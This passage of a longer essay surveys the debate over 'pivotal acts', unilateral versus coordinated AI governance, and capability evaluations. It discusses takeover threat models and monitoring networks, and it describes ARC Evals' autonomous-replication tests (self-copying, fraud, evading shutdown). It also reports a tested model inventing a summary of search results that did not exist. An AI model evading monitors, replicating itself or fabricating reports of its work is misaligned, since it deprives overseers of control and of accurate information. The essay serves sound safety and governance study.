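Jan Kulveit, the alignment researcher whose comment had compared AI safety to running a nuclear power station, thought that a pivotal act was mostly a "wrong-way reduction". He took the phrase from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a messy, ambiguous problem with a clear-cut one that turns out to be harder. Reducing the danger from AI is messy, and it is more appealing to think up a specific scenario, such as tiny robots destroying GPUs. But that scenario requires an AI that can be trusted to carry it out.

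Kulveit thought the first simplification led to others. If only some actions count as pivotal, it is natural to divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform them and weak ones that can't. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, then divide into those that work only on weak systems and those that also work on strong ones. After several such divisions, a person has many yes-or-no categories and few ways to describe partial progress. Kulveit preferred to ask what pushes AI development in a better direction, such as profit, the culture of engineers or the practical usefulness of alignment methods. Developers may want aligned systems because they perform better, for instance, though he did not claim that this would be enough.

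Bensinger answered that the tidy problem was no harder than the messy one, but its difficulty was easier to see and feel. A vague plan seems more hopeful than one with definite events because nobody has yet looked for the places where it can fail. He agreed that people can be too specific too early, but thought effective altruists had mostly made the opposite mistake.

This reply is fair to people who only say that somebody should regulate AI. It is less fair to Kulveit, whose nuclear power station example includes plenty of detail about many safeguards. A proposal can be as specific about many small measures as about one large one, though it is harder to show that the small measures would be enough.

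Commenting on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Kulveit suggested that much of the disagreement came from how likely people thought disaster was if nobody did anything unusual. Someone who thinks it nearly certain has little to lose and may favour a gamble, while someone a bit more hopeful has more to lose and will like the gamble less, especially if nobody can say how badly it might turn out. Bensinger rejected the comparison with gambling and likened a pivotal act to the particular key that opens a particular lock.

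### Comparing the two plans

Wentworth objected that Critch had listed the problems with aiming to act alone but had not shown that they were worse than the problem of getting all the major governments to act together. A critic, Wentworth wrote, has to argue either that a unilateral act is so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one would not reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for joint action would. He assumed most critics meant the second.

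Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without considering the intentions that must come before it, since nobody can build a project for such an act without frightening other companies. Wentworth said he had taken others' reactions into account and still thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, which outweighed everything else.

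Neither of them gave figures, so the ones that follow are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose that a unilateral act would succeed 1% of the time and a multilateral one 0.1% of the time, and that success guarantees survival. Suppose also that humanity has a 20% chance of surviving if the chosen plan fails, perhaps because alignment turns out to be easy. With the multilateral plan, the overall chance of survival is

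0.1% + (99.9% × 20%) = 20.08%.

With the unilateral plan, if planning it does no harm, the chance is

1% + (99% × 20%) = 20.8%.

The unilateral plan is ten times as likely to succeed, but it is ahead by only 0.72 percentage points. If merely intending it lowers the 20% by more than about 0.73 points, to below 19.27%, the multilateral plan is better. The result is different when survival is less likely to begin with:

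| Chance of survival if the plan fails | Drop that cancels the unilateral plan's advantage | The same drop as a share of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.18 points | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.45 points | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.73 points | 3.6% |
| 5% | 0.86 points | 17% |
| 1% | 0.90 points | 90% |

If humanity's chance of survival without the unilateral plan is below about 0.9%, the plan is the better choice even if planning it reduces that chance to zero. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certain to die otherwise can therefore accept that planning causes all the harms Critch describes and still agree with Wentworth. For someone who gives humanity a one-in-five chance, a little extra racing is enough to make the plan the worse choice. Much of the dispute, even when argued in political terms, is about how hard alignment is.

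The figures also show why "orders of magnitude" does not settle the matter, since a large ratio between two tiny chances is still a tiny difference. If the unilateral act succeeds 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as the multilateral one, planning it would have to lower the 20% by more than 8.8 points to be the worse choice. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, a thousand times as often as the multilateral one, a drop of just over 0.08 points would be enough.

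The example also doesn't account for how the difficulty of alignment lowers the unilateral plan's chance of success. A company can't safely perform a pivotal act with a misaligned AI, whereas governments don't need an aligned AI to forbid people from building dangerous AI. If alignment is so hard that the unilateral act succeeds only 0.05% of the time, it does worse than the multilateral plan in every row of the table, even without counting the harm of planning it. The case for acting alone is therefore strongest if alignment is too hard for most developers but feasible for the one with the plan.

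### When several groups can act alone

Another argument against unilateral action would apply even if rivals never heard of the plan. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups that all want what is best for everyone, each of which can take some step without the others' agreement. Each group estimates the step's value and acts if the estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The step goes ahead if even one group favors it, so the most optimistic group decides for everybody.

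In one example, twenty countries can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and the planet cools.

Now suppose that ten groups could each perform a pivotal act, that acting would in fact be a mistake, and that each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is

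1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Each group is 95% reliable, but there is only about a 60% chance that none of them makes the mistake. If the groups err independently, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is one group's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of groups. Real groups' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because AI developers read the same papers and use similar tests. That brings the chance of at least one mistake below 40%, and if the groups' judgements always agreed, it would be 5%.

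The curse is relevant to Scott Alexander's question about systematic bias because it can occur without such bias. Even if every group's estimates are right on average, the group that acts is likely to be one whose estimate was too high.

It also reveals a weakness in one of Wentworth's analogies. He imagined a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses, and said that its inventors should obviously release it without waiting a decade or more for regulators. He stipulated that the virus works as described. Real inventors could only believe that it does, and the people most willing to release it would include those who had missed a flaw.

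Bostrom and colleagues proposed that groups in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is to require a larger margin before acting. In their model, a group that knows of one other group in the same position should act only if its estimate is about half a standard deviation above the break-even point. With four groups in total, the margin rises to a full standard deviation. Groups could also share information, follow existing laws or hold a vote. If the ten groups in the example voted and needed six in favour, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about three in a million, again assuming independent errors.

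Secrecy makes most of these remedies difficult. *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation* gives the example of someone who has the blueprint for an AGI and is considering deploying it. This person would not want to tell many people, because someone might steal the blueprint. They can still allow for error in their own judgement and become more reluctant to act, but without knowing what others think.

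Neither Critch nor Christiano used the unilateralist's curse in these 2022 posts, although it would have strengthened their case. The harms Critch describes depend mostly on how colleagues and rivals react to a plan, while those Christiano describes depend on how states react to power. The curse applies regardless of these reactions, as long as several groups can act and there is some uncertainty about whether they should.

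Bostrom and colleagues noted that the unilateralist's curse also arises when any member of a group can block something, as when every signatory must ratify a treaty before it takes effect. If ten states must all agree to a good treaty and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing. A plan for many states to act together is therefore less prone to this kind of error if it does not give each of them a veto.

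History also gives reason for caution about the argument. The paper concedes that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority, and discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its criticism on this concession. The original paper answers that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Neither point is much comfort about a pivotal act, which could end the world if the people behind it were wrong, while Ellsberg's leak could at worst have done serious damage.

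Defenders of pivotal acts can use the same arithmetic to support their case. A developer can also build an AGI without anyone else's consent, after wrongly judging it safe. If each of ten developers has the same 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one releases a misaligned AGI is about 40%, and it rises as the technology spreads. A successful pivotal act would end that situation by leaving only one group able to decide whether to build one.

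## Prevention by many actors: standards, monitoring and state action

Critch wanted much the same result as the people he criticised. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he called that result a pivotal outcome and distinguished it from the means of reaching it, which could be a single pivotal act or a pivotal process shared among many institutions. He thought a process would be safer because it can change the world piece by piece, and easier because no company would keep alarming the others by preparing to change everything on its own. He admitted that getting so many institutions to cooperate is very difficult, and he did not predict that they would manage it.

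### The "AI immune system"

Critch imagined an "AI immune system" as an example of a pivotal outcome. The whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of non-nuclear EMP emitters would stand ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch asked readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that this would be enough to make humanity safe. Creating the system would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them and each state installed them on its own territory.

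Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such measures are frightening. A vague proposal easily sounds less frightening than a specific one, but nobody can judge whether it is until its author gives the details.

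This criticism is harsh, since Critch had offered the example as a placeholder, but the question about refusal needs an answer. Either somebody coerces the countries that reject the network, or the network leaves them out and a rogue AI can run there. Dividing the work among many states makes it harder for any one of them to abuse the system, but it does not make the other countries consent.

A commenter who builds secure hardware and software thought people exaggerated how easily a clever attacker can break into a well-designed system, and he sketched a monitor that would be hard to subvert. In his design, many machines inspect internet traffic, and each can send only encrypted alerts in a fixed format to a central computer with no connection to the wider network. Each machine also sends a regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, so that the central computer can detect a crash.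 A person reviews every alert before anyone acts on it.

He was much less confident that the monitor would know what to look for. He doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour, and a detector that makes mistakes can fail without anyone hacking it. Another commenter listed the options:

- An imprecise detector that reacts quickly will shut down nearly everything.
- An imprecise detector that reacts slowly will miss a rogue AI.
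- A precise detector that nobody updates has to be right from the start, including about AI methods that people have not invented yet.
- A precise detector with regular updates gives an attacker a new target, namely the people and software that supply the updates.

If the network watched a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would raise a thousand false alarms a year. The security engineer believed that non-nuclear EMP weapons still rely on explosive warheads, so acting on an alarm would amount to firing a missile. He asked what would happen if the suspect computer was in China or Russia.

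Other readers asked whether any pivotal process could work. One pointed out that the usual example of a pivotal act at least has a clear result, which is that nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI, and said he knew of no equally concrete process. Bensinger welcomed the idea of a process but worried that each added step and participant would make a plan's flaws harder to see and slow down the most careful projects. Kulveit answered that looking for pivotal acts leads people to ignore useful measures, such as one with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Such a measure is worth having, but somebody would still have to deal with the developers it didn't persuade.

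### A careful company and a neutral agency

Karnofsky filled in much of what Critch had left open. He used a method he called nearcasting, which means asking what people should do if AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. His scenario centers on Magma, a fictional AI company whose name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma believes it can build such "transformative" AI within a year. It then has between six months and two years to make the AI safe before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

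In Yudkowsky's best case, the first few groups would have a similar amount of time, three months to two years. He and Karnofsky therefore disagreed less about how much time there might be than about what people could do with it. Karnofsky, however, assumed his figure to build a scenario and did not present it as a forecast.

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, described Magma's predicament as a choice between action risk and inaction risk. Action risk is the danger that Magma's own AI is misaligned and takes control from humanity. If Magma avoids this by not building such an AI, it faces inaction risk, the danger that somebody else builds one, perhaps with less care. Supporters of pivotal acts saw the same two dangers, but Karnofsky looked for ways to reduce both gradually.

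Karnofsky added a second fictional actor, the IAIA, or International AI Agency, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private non-profit that companies allow to monitor them to an international body backed by a treaty. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and the IAIA both do what is best for humanity and trust each other to do so. He admitted that this was rosy, and that with less trust the two might end up working against each other.

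He divided the scenario into three phases, though he expected the boundaries to be fuzzy.

| Phase | What Magma does | What the IAIA does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI is yet both transformative and reliably safe | Works on alignment and security, makes deals with rivals, produces evidence about the danger | Monitors AI projects, spreads good practice, censures unsafe projects or has them shut down |
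| 2. Magma has such an AI, but careless developers may soon deploy unsafe ones | Supplies defensive products, improves alignment methods, tries to stay ahead | Uses safe AI to detect violations, raises safety requirements, turns to governments if these measures fail |
| 3. The risk from misaligned AI is low everywhere | Tries to put AI to good use and to keep it from people who would seize power | May broker a settlement between rival powers |

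### Before anyone has a safe and powerful AI

In the first phase, Magma tries to slow the race by making deals with its competitors. These might range from sharing safety information to a full merger. If other companies own part of Magma, for example, they profit when it succeeds and have less reason to rush. Karnofsky thought such deals would become easier once Magma was clearly in the lead, since in 2022 companies still had very different ideas about which of them would matter. The deals would also have to comply with antitrust law.

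Magma also produces what Karnofsky called public goods, such as demonstrations of AI systems exploiting security holes or manipulating their supervisors. This is close to Critch's proposal that a company should show surprising abilities to neutral outsiders. But Karnofsky also wanted Magma to look for evidence that the danger was small, because careful developers could then move faster.

Some information is dangerous to share. If a careless group stole the weights of Magma's model (the numbers it acquires in training), it could run the model without having to train it. Karnofsky wanted to keep such information secret and share safety methods widely. This is difficult when the same facts show how dangerous a system is and help people build one. He suggested sharing these facts only with careful developers, but did not settle how Magma or the IAIA would decide who was careful. Rivals who were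 excluded would presumably dispute the decision and, if Magma had made it, suspect the company of protecting its lead.

The IAIA's powers in this phase depend on its legal position. A private agency can publicly criticise companies, recommend penalties, or give endorsements that might help companies recruit staff or obtain computing power. With legal authority, it could penalise companies that fail audits or take too few precautions, and close them down if necessary. Karnofsky wanted it to consider drastic action even in this phase if someone seemed about to deploy a catastrophic system.

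### Defending the world with safe AI

The second phase begins when Magma can be confident that one of its systems is very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky expected that such a system could find and repair security holes before a misaligned AI exploited them, speed up alignment research, and help governments monitor each other's AI projects without exposing trade secrets. It would also compete with misaligned systems for money and influence, much as in Christiano's argument about using up free energy.

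Defence of this kind works only if the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones. The power required rises as unsafe systems improve. Each round of defence might give Magma enough time to build a stronger system that is still safe, which would then defend against the next generation of unsafe ones. Magma therefore has to keep advancing AI to make the world safe from it. Karnofsky described this as a tightrope, since a company loses its influence over the outcome if it falls behind but may cause the disaster itself if it hurries.

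Safe AI would strengthen the IAIA too, which might offer defensive products only to states that allow inspections. States that refused would then face a penalty short of war. The IAIA could also require any system above a set capability level to do as well on alignment tests as it would if its developers had used the best known methods. This rule resembles later capability thresholds.

Karnofsky thought the third phase might not be peaceful, since several governments or groups might try to gain permanent control of the world. A company like Magma might then help a "beneficial coalition" to dominate global affairs. Christiano had objected to pivotal acts partly because they would give a company the power to dictate a new world order, and a company that chooses which coalition should win would come close to having that power. Karnofsky's default, however, was to leave existing governments in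 place and treat improving them as a task for the whole world.

### Force as a last resort

Karnofsky thought that standards and defensive products might not be enough. Alignment methods might stop working as systems became more capable, and careless developers might outspend careful ones. Attack might also be so much easier than defense that a few unsafe systems could do catastrophic damage even if most others were safe.

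If any of this happened, he thought the IAIA might call on governments to suppress dangerous AI development everywhere by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military intervention. He compared this effort to earlier action against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. He also raised the possibility of building AI chips that outsiders could monitor or shut down.

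This answer to Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse includes violence. People who prefer a process to a pivotal act want someone different to make the decision, but they are not always more peaceful. In Karnofsky's version, governments use force on the advice or orders of an agency that many of them respect. Magma can argue for force but has less influence. Other companies would have less to fear from this arrangement than from a competitor with the same weapons. A country facing a military threat might see little difference between the two, particularly if it had no part in creating the agency.

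He also worried about how governments would react to a warning. An official who hears that the next AI could overpower everyone may decide to deploy one before a rival does. So he wanted the warning to come from someone who already knew the officials well and understood how to approach them.

Karnofsky's most extreme case comes close to a pivotal act. Magma and the IAIA might have an AI that could help governments stop other projects, through advanced surveillance or weapons, but still fear that it was misaligned. Karnofsky could imagine that they should recommend using it anyway if others would otherwise deploy something worse. He called this a true last resort and wanted a high bar for it, because people in this position tend to believe the world is better off if they act first. Scott Alexander had asked whether there was any reason to expect a group to be biased in this way when it compares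 its own AI with its rivals'. Karnofsky thought there was, and a second organisation with no stake in Magma's success would provide some protection against that bias.

### Why he did not call for a regulator in 2022

Despite giving the agency such a large role, Karnofsky did not think it was a good idea to push for an actual regulatory body at the time, and he doubted that heavy regulation of AI would be productive yet. He thought people should first work out how to monitor AI projects around the world and how to tell whether a particular system is dangerous. They should also train staff who could collect information from rival companies and explain it to governments. He wanted this preparation to begin long before there was demand for a change of policy, because he expected the change to go much better if experts had already studied the details.

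Waiting is risky because Magma might have little more than six months before others are likely to deploy comparable AI, and a treaty organisation could take longer than that to set up. But an agency that began work before anyone could recognise a dangerous system would have little to enforce, and it might lose credibility by making rules that turned out to be wrong.

Karnofsky mostly imagined an agency without fixed instructions of the form "if X happens, do Y". It would rely mainly on informal legitimacy, attracting such good staff and giving such well-argued advice that governments would normally follow it. Laws might also authorise governments in advance to act quickly on its recommendations. This would let the agency respond to dangers that nobody had foreseen. But its influence would depend heavily on its reputation, even when following its advice could mean giving up a powerful technology.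 Fixed rules are cruder, but governments know that others can see when they break them.

### Estimates of success

Late in 2022 Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and a co-author extended Karnofsky's analysis and estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Lifland put it at 25% and the co-author at 56%. After a few months of full-time work, Lifland thought his estimate would probably fall between 10% and 50%, and the co-author thought theirs would probably fall between 42% and 78%. Both assumed that the leading company was careful and had at least six months to spare, and Lifland said he might be significantly more pessimistic otherwise.

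The co-author's estimate had several parts. The chance that AI would follow its makers' intentions without months of special work was 10% to 60%. If it did not, there was a 50% chance that Magma would have useful AI assistants to help with the problem. With them, it would avoid catastrophe 50% to 90% of the time, and without them 10% of the time. The midpoints of these ranges give

35% + 65% × (50% × 70% + 50% × 10%) = 61%,

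a little above the 56% from the co-author's own model. More than half of the total comes from the first term, the possibility that alignment is easy. The estimate therefore gives little support to any particular plan for monitoring or enforcement.

Lifland and his co-author both thought that even a large change in effort would make little difference. Lifland estimated that losing half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, would reduce the chance of survival by about 3% in relative terms, or less than one percentage point. The co-author's figure was 0.4%. Lifland explained that success depended mostly on how hard alignment was, which nobody can control.

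Lifland and a co-author also suggested changing Magma's plan so that leading companies agree in advance to deploy whichever AI proves most aligned, no matter who built it. Karnofsky mostly had Magma deploy its own AI, but the company that spends most on safety does not always end up with the safest system. Suppose Magma has a 10% chance of producing an aligned AI and a rival has a 4% chance. Suppose also, using figures invented for this example, that a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 5% of misaligned ones. Magma's system then fails the test about 86% of the time, and a failure lowers the chance that it is aligned to about 1%. That is below the rival's 4%, so Magma should now prefer to let the rival try. The agreement would also give companies less reason to race, though it requires a test that they all trust.

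In his December essay, Karnofsky wrote that the situation would be nerve-racking even if safety added only about 10% to the work of building a powerful AI, because so many developers might try to skip the extra 10%.

### Whether safe AI can protect people from unsafe AI

Karnofsky's second phase depends on defence being possible. Byrnes, whose October 2022 post had argued that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, was still very pessimistic about defence in a later post, *Four visions of Transformative AI success*. This was probably his biggest reason for rejecting the view that obedient AI helpers would keep humanity safe. He thought people who held this view tended to imagine humans closely supervising the helpers when they considered safety, but imagine the helpers thinking and acting at full speed when they considered whether the helpers could defeat a hostile AI. These assumptions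 are incompatible because close supervision would slow the helpers down.

Byrnes argued that competition makes this worse. People who let their AIs make fast decisions for reasons nobody understands will gain an advantage over those who check each decision, and human control may soon disappear. One reader thought the disadvantage of checking could be small, since an AI could plan a whole project alone and ask a person for approval only at a few important points. That would help more with a long research project than with an attack that is over in minutes.

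Commenters on *AGI Ruin* had argued about the same issue in June 2022. One claimed that even a more capable aligned AGI could not protect the world without going far beyond what is politically acceptable. Carl Shulman, who later advised Karnofsky on his deployment analysis, disagreed. He thought an aligned AGI with a lead could use that lead to develop far better technology, expand into space without entering any state's territory, and become strong enough to block attacks on people.

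The commenter doubted that the company would allow this. If DeepMind asked an aligned AGI what to do next, the AGI might recommend that it be allowed to redesign itself and think of every way to destroy the world, so that it could prepare defences. A company careful enough to have built an aligned AGI would probably refuse and return to publishing papers on cancer, until a less careful rival's AI killed everyone. Governments might also be slow to give an AI access to the computers that run their armed forces and power grids, even if it needed that access to repair them. The commenter cited COVID-19 as a case where people had the ability to act but lacked permission or organisation. Scientists apparently designed a working vaccine in a day, but the pandemic continued.

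A trusted agency could remove some of these objections to relying on one company's AI by negotiating access before an emergency. It could do less about the commenter's other worry, that AGI would soon run on hardware that many people own. Sharing a safe design doesn't help if a developer who receives it uses a different one. Byrnes thought it was probably possible in theory to run a human-level AI on a single consumer GPU, given the right algorithms. Stopping such AI forever would then require halting progress on algorithms or sending police from house to house to confiscate GPUs, and he thought neither was at all likely.

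The first dangerous systems may be easier to defend against than the examples in this debate suggest. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a misaligned AI might attempt a takeover while it is still weak and likely to fail, because it expects its makers to replace it and prefers a small chance to none. It might also overestimate its strength. A failed attempt could give governments the evidence they had lacked, but a developer cannot count on the first attempt failing.

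Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, wrote in a later review of Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky that she shared some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", because it contains too many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments. She preferred to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. This term leaves open who operates the system and whether it is a weapon, a monitoring network or a large number of security products, but it keeps Yudkowsky's technical requirement that the aligned AI be capable enough to be useful in such a system. Kosoy expected that making an AI safe might also make it less capable, and that the larger this loss, the more the world would have to rely on governments to stop people from building unsafe AI first.

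## How tests and thresholds became the means of enforcement

A government that wants to stop people from building unsafe AI has to be able to recognise it. Supporters of pivotal acts had less need to worry about this, because a developer that thinks its rivals are reckless can act on its own judgment. Companies, regulators and states that share the decision have to agree first. From 2023, a leading proposal for reaching agreement was to test what each AI system can do and decide in advance which results would call for stronger safeguards or a halt.

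### From a shared decision to a test

Nobody set out the whole argument in order during the 2022 debate, but one can piece it together from what Critch and Karnofsky wanted:

1. No developer should shut down the others on its own authority, so outsiders have to do it together.
2. The outsiders did not build the system and have little reason to trust a competitor's warnings about it, so they need evidence that they can check.
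3. They need a rule that names what developers may not do. A ban on "reckless" development would not be enough, since every developer thinks of itself as careful.
4. Someone has to measure whether a particular system falls under the rule.
5. The rule has to state the consequence. Otherwise people will start arguing about what to do only once the dangerous system exists.

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, regardless of whether it tends to. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a stop are required. An evaluation can show that a system has reached a threshold, but neither the evaluation nor the threshold gives anyone the power to impose the safeguards or the stop.

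The argument shows that the outsiders need some measurement, but it doesn't have to be a test of ability. Inspectors could review a developer's safety practices, or a panel of experts could give an opinion, which is closer to how Karnofsky imagined his agency working. But in 2023 ability was easier to test than alignment. Researchers could often show that a system was too weak to do much harm, but nobody knew how to show that a powerful one was aligned.

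### Why developers might build something dangerous

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, gave the fullest early statement of the case at a 2023 effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. She ran ARC Evals, a small project within Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

Barnes asked how a developer might release an AI that threatened everyone's survival. She doubted that anyone would do so on purpose. More probably, the developer would wrongly believe the system was safe, or would know about the risk but feel that somebody else was about to do something dangerous anyway, or some combination of the two. A good enough test would correct the mistaken belief. It would also relieve the pressure from rivals if all developers had agreed on how to respond to a given result, because each could then expect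 the others to hold back too.

She thought companies might accept this more readily than their behaviour suggested. She argued that any reasonable person would sign a promise not to build something that would kill everyone, if the promise really matched that danger. In her view, companies held back because they lacked good measurements and auditors they could trust. She planned to write a good set of standards, get some friendly companies to adopt them, and then ask governments to make them compulsory. She expected that officials would be glad to have the work done for them, and that the rules would be more likely to address the actual risk.

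Barnes hoped her plan might delay dangerous AI systems by about a year, at a time when AI would be capable enough to help with alignment research. She said it could not delay them indefinitely. Bensinger had argued that a pivotal act fails if it only delays disaster, and Barnes's plan would also fail by that standard. It makes sense only if a year of research with much better tools is very valuable, or if governments use the time to build something more lasting.

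### The first threshold

Her team began by testing for autonomous replication, which meant finding out whether people could get a model to copy itself, acquire money and computing power, and avoid being shut down, if they were allowed to give it extra training for the purpose. She chose this ability because many of the plausible routes to catastrophe for the next few generations of models included a stage at which the system spread across the internet and became hard to stop. It also seemed likely to come before more extreme abilities. For example, a system that can rapidly redesign itself should at least be able to make a small change to its own program without crashing. If a model couldn't replicate autonomously, the team could therefore rule out a whole range of dangers.

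Testing whether a model could run itself on a server could not rule out every danger. Barnes pointed out that a model that was bad at this might still help someone build a biological weapon, or push many users towards an opinion.

To run the test, the researchers wrote a small program that repeatedly asked the model for its next action, carried out the action on a server, and gave the model the result. The model could run code, start a new copy of itself with a separate task, or think out loud. It then had to attempt jobs that replication would probably involve:

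- improving the program that gave it these tools;
- writing a convincing message or setting up a website to defraud someone;
- paying for a new server, copying the program onto it and starting a language model there;
- getting a person to do something that it could not do itself.

The researchers could not let a model commit real fraud, so they simulated the consequences. ARC Evals explained that if the model tried to send an email, the email went to one of the researchers, who answered in the recipient's place.

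Barnes showed how text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022 and one of the most capable then open to the public, handled a programming task. It had to add an indicator of how much more text the model could take in. The model sensibly started a second copy of itself to find where the program already dealt with this. The second copy searched the code, found nothing, and saved the empty result in a file. It then opened the file, wrote a summary of matches that didn't exist, and passed it back to the first copy. In other attempts the model quite often ruined its own work, for example by deleting every file on the server.

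These early failures do not show what AI systems could do by 2026. Even at the time, Barnes saw some reason for caution in them, because the model had broken the job into reasonable parts and used suitable commands before going wrong. A few years earlier, it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself, but people could now identify the steps at which the model failed and imagine a later one getting past them.

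### What the tests cost

The method required researchers to invent the outside world's responses and, for some tasks, to judge whether the model had succeeded. They also corrected the model's mistakes to see how close it was to succeeding. A model that finished the task after three corrections was close to the threshold, but there was a larger safety margin if it went on to make five new kinds of error.

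Barnes admitted that this made the tests expensive and subjective. The expense did not worry her much, because she thought a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training something that might destroy the world should spend at least a few percent of that on checking. For a $300 million training run, 3% would be $9 million, a lot for a small non-profit but not for the company.

The subjectivity was harder to deal with. If the result depends partly on an auditor's opinion, a developer can suspect that the auditor dislikes it if it fails, and its rivals can suspect favouritism if it passes. Barnes proposed describing the human part of the test in as much detail as possible, but she expected some discretion would always remain. This is a serious weakness because the test is mainly meant to give parties who distrust each other something to agree on.

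The team published its first results later in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) used the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", adding the ability to cope with new challenges outside the laboratory. In *ARC Evals new report* (2023), the team thought it highly unlikely that casual users of the tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude could come close to the threshold without fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples. But fine-tuning by the companies for unrelated purposes could add considerably to the relevant abilities, as could better instructions and supporting software. A model that fails in one set-up may therefore pass in another, even if its original training is unchanged.

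In Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (July 2024), Barnes explained that her team started with a story of how something terrible might happen and worked out what the AI would have to do in it. They turned those activities into tasks that a computer could run repeatedly, then looked for shorter, cheaper tasks that would give similar information. The most realistic tasks might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing alone. The team can repeat cheaper tasks more often, but each simplification may remove whatever made the real activity hard.

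Humans could also fail these tests for reasons other than a lack of ability. A research engineer from Anthropic scored zero on one of the tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. If an AI had done the same, someone reading the score might have concluded that it lacked an ability the engineer presumably had.

### When a trusted test is enough

A simple game makes Barnes's point about pressure from rivals easier to assess. Two developers have each reached a threshold and must decide whether to pause or race. The numbers, invented for illustration, show how good each outcome is for developers A and B, in that order.

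| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both pause. But a developer that pauses alone gets nothing, so it matters what each expects of the other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause. A can then expect

- 8*p* from pausing, and
- 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p* from racing.

Pausing is better for A when 8*p* is greater than 2 + 4*p*, that is, when *p* is above 50%. The same holds for B. Two developers who would both prefer to pause may still race if each thinks the other is only 40% likely to pause. They can pause out of self-interest, without the threat of punishment, if a trusted test shows both of them that they have reached the agreed threshold and each can see that the other has stopped.

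A capability evaluation is not enough to verify that the other developer has stopped, because it measures only what an existing system can do. A developer could pass the inspection of one model while secretly training the next. More rivals also make a pause harder. If A faces ten others and any one of them can spoil the pause by racing, A has to be more than 50% sure that all ten will stop. If their decisions are independent, each must be about 93% likely to stop, because 0.93 to the tenth power is roughly 0.5.

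Suppose that racing against a developer that has paused pays 9 instead of 6, perhaps because the winner would dominate a huge market. Racing yields 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 7*p*, which is more than the 8*p* from pausing, whatever *p* is. A would race even if it were certain that B would pause. B would do the same, and each would get 2 instead of the 8 it would get if both paused. Trust doesn't help here, so someone has to make racing less attractive.

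A large enough penalty does this. Racing gains a developer 1 point if the other pauses (9 instead of 8) and 2 points if the other races (2 instead of 0). A penalty above 2 therefore guarantees restraint if it is sure to be imposed. A penalty between 1 and 2 is enough only if the developers also trust each other to some extent. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, each must again be more than 50% sure that the other will pause. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the penalty must be above 8 to deter as well as a sure penalty above 2.

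The test may also change how much a developer values racing, which is the other half of Barnes's argument. Suppose A saw no danger and valued racing while B pauses at 9, but a test convinces it that racing has a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0. That value falls to 6, and the value to A of both racing falls from 2 to about 1.3. Pausing is then the better choice if A is more than 40% sure that B will pause too. So if A believes the test, some trust in B is enough to make pausing worthwhile, without the penalty that was needed before.

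People disagree about which game resembles the real race. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who by then worked for Anthropic, wrote that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He did not find it plausible that the rest of the industry would slow down if one company did. If he is right, a better test would not be enough to produce a general pause, and somebody would have to impose one.

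A penalty also gives developers a reason to avoid discovering that they have crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for changing its own policy, since declaring that it had crossed a higher threshold would have been very costly. An outside examiner has less reason to avoid that finding, though it still depends on the developer for access to the system.

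### Agreeing on a condition

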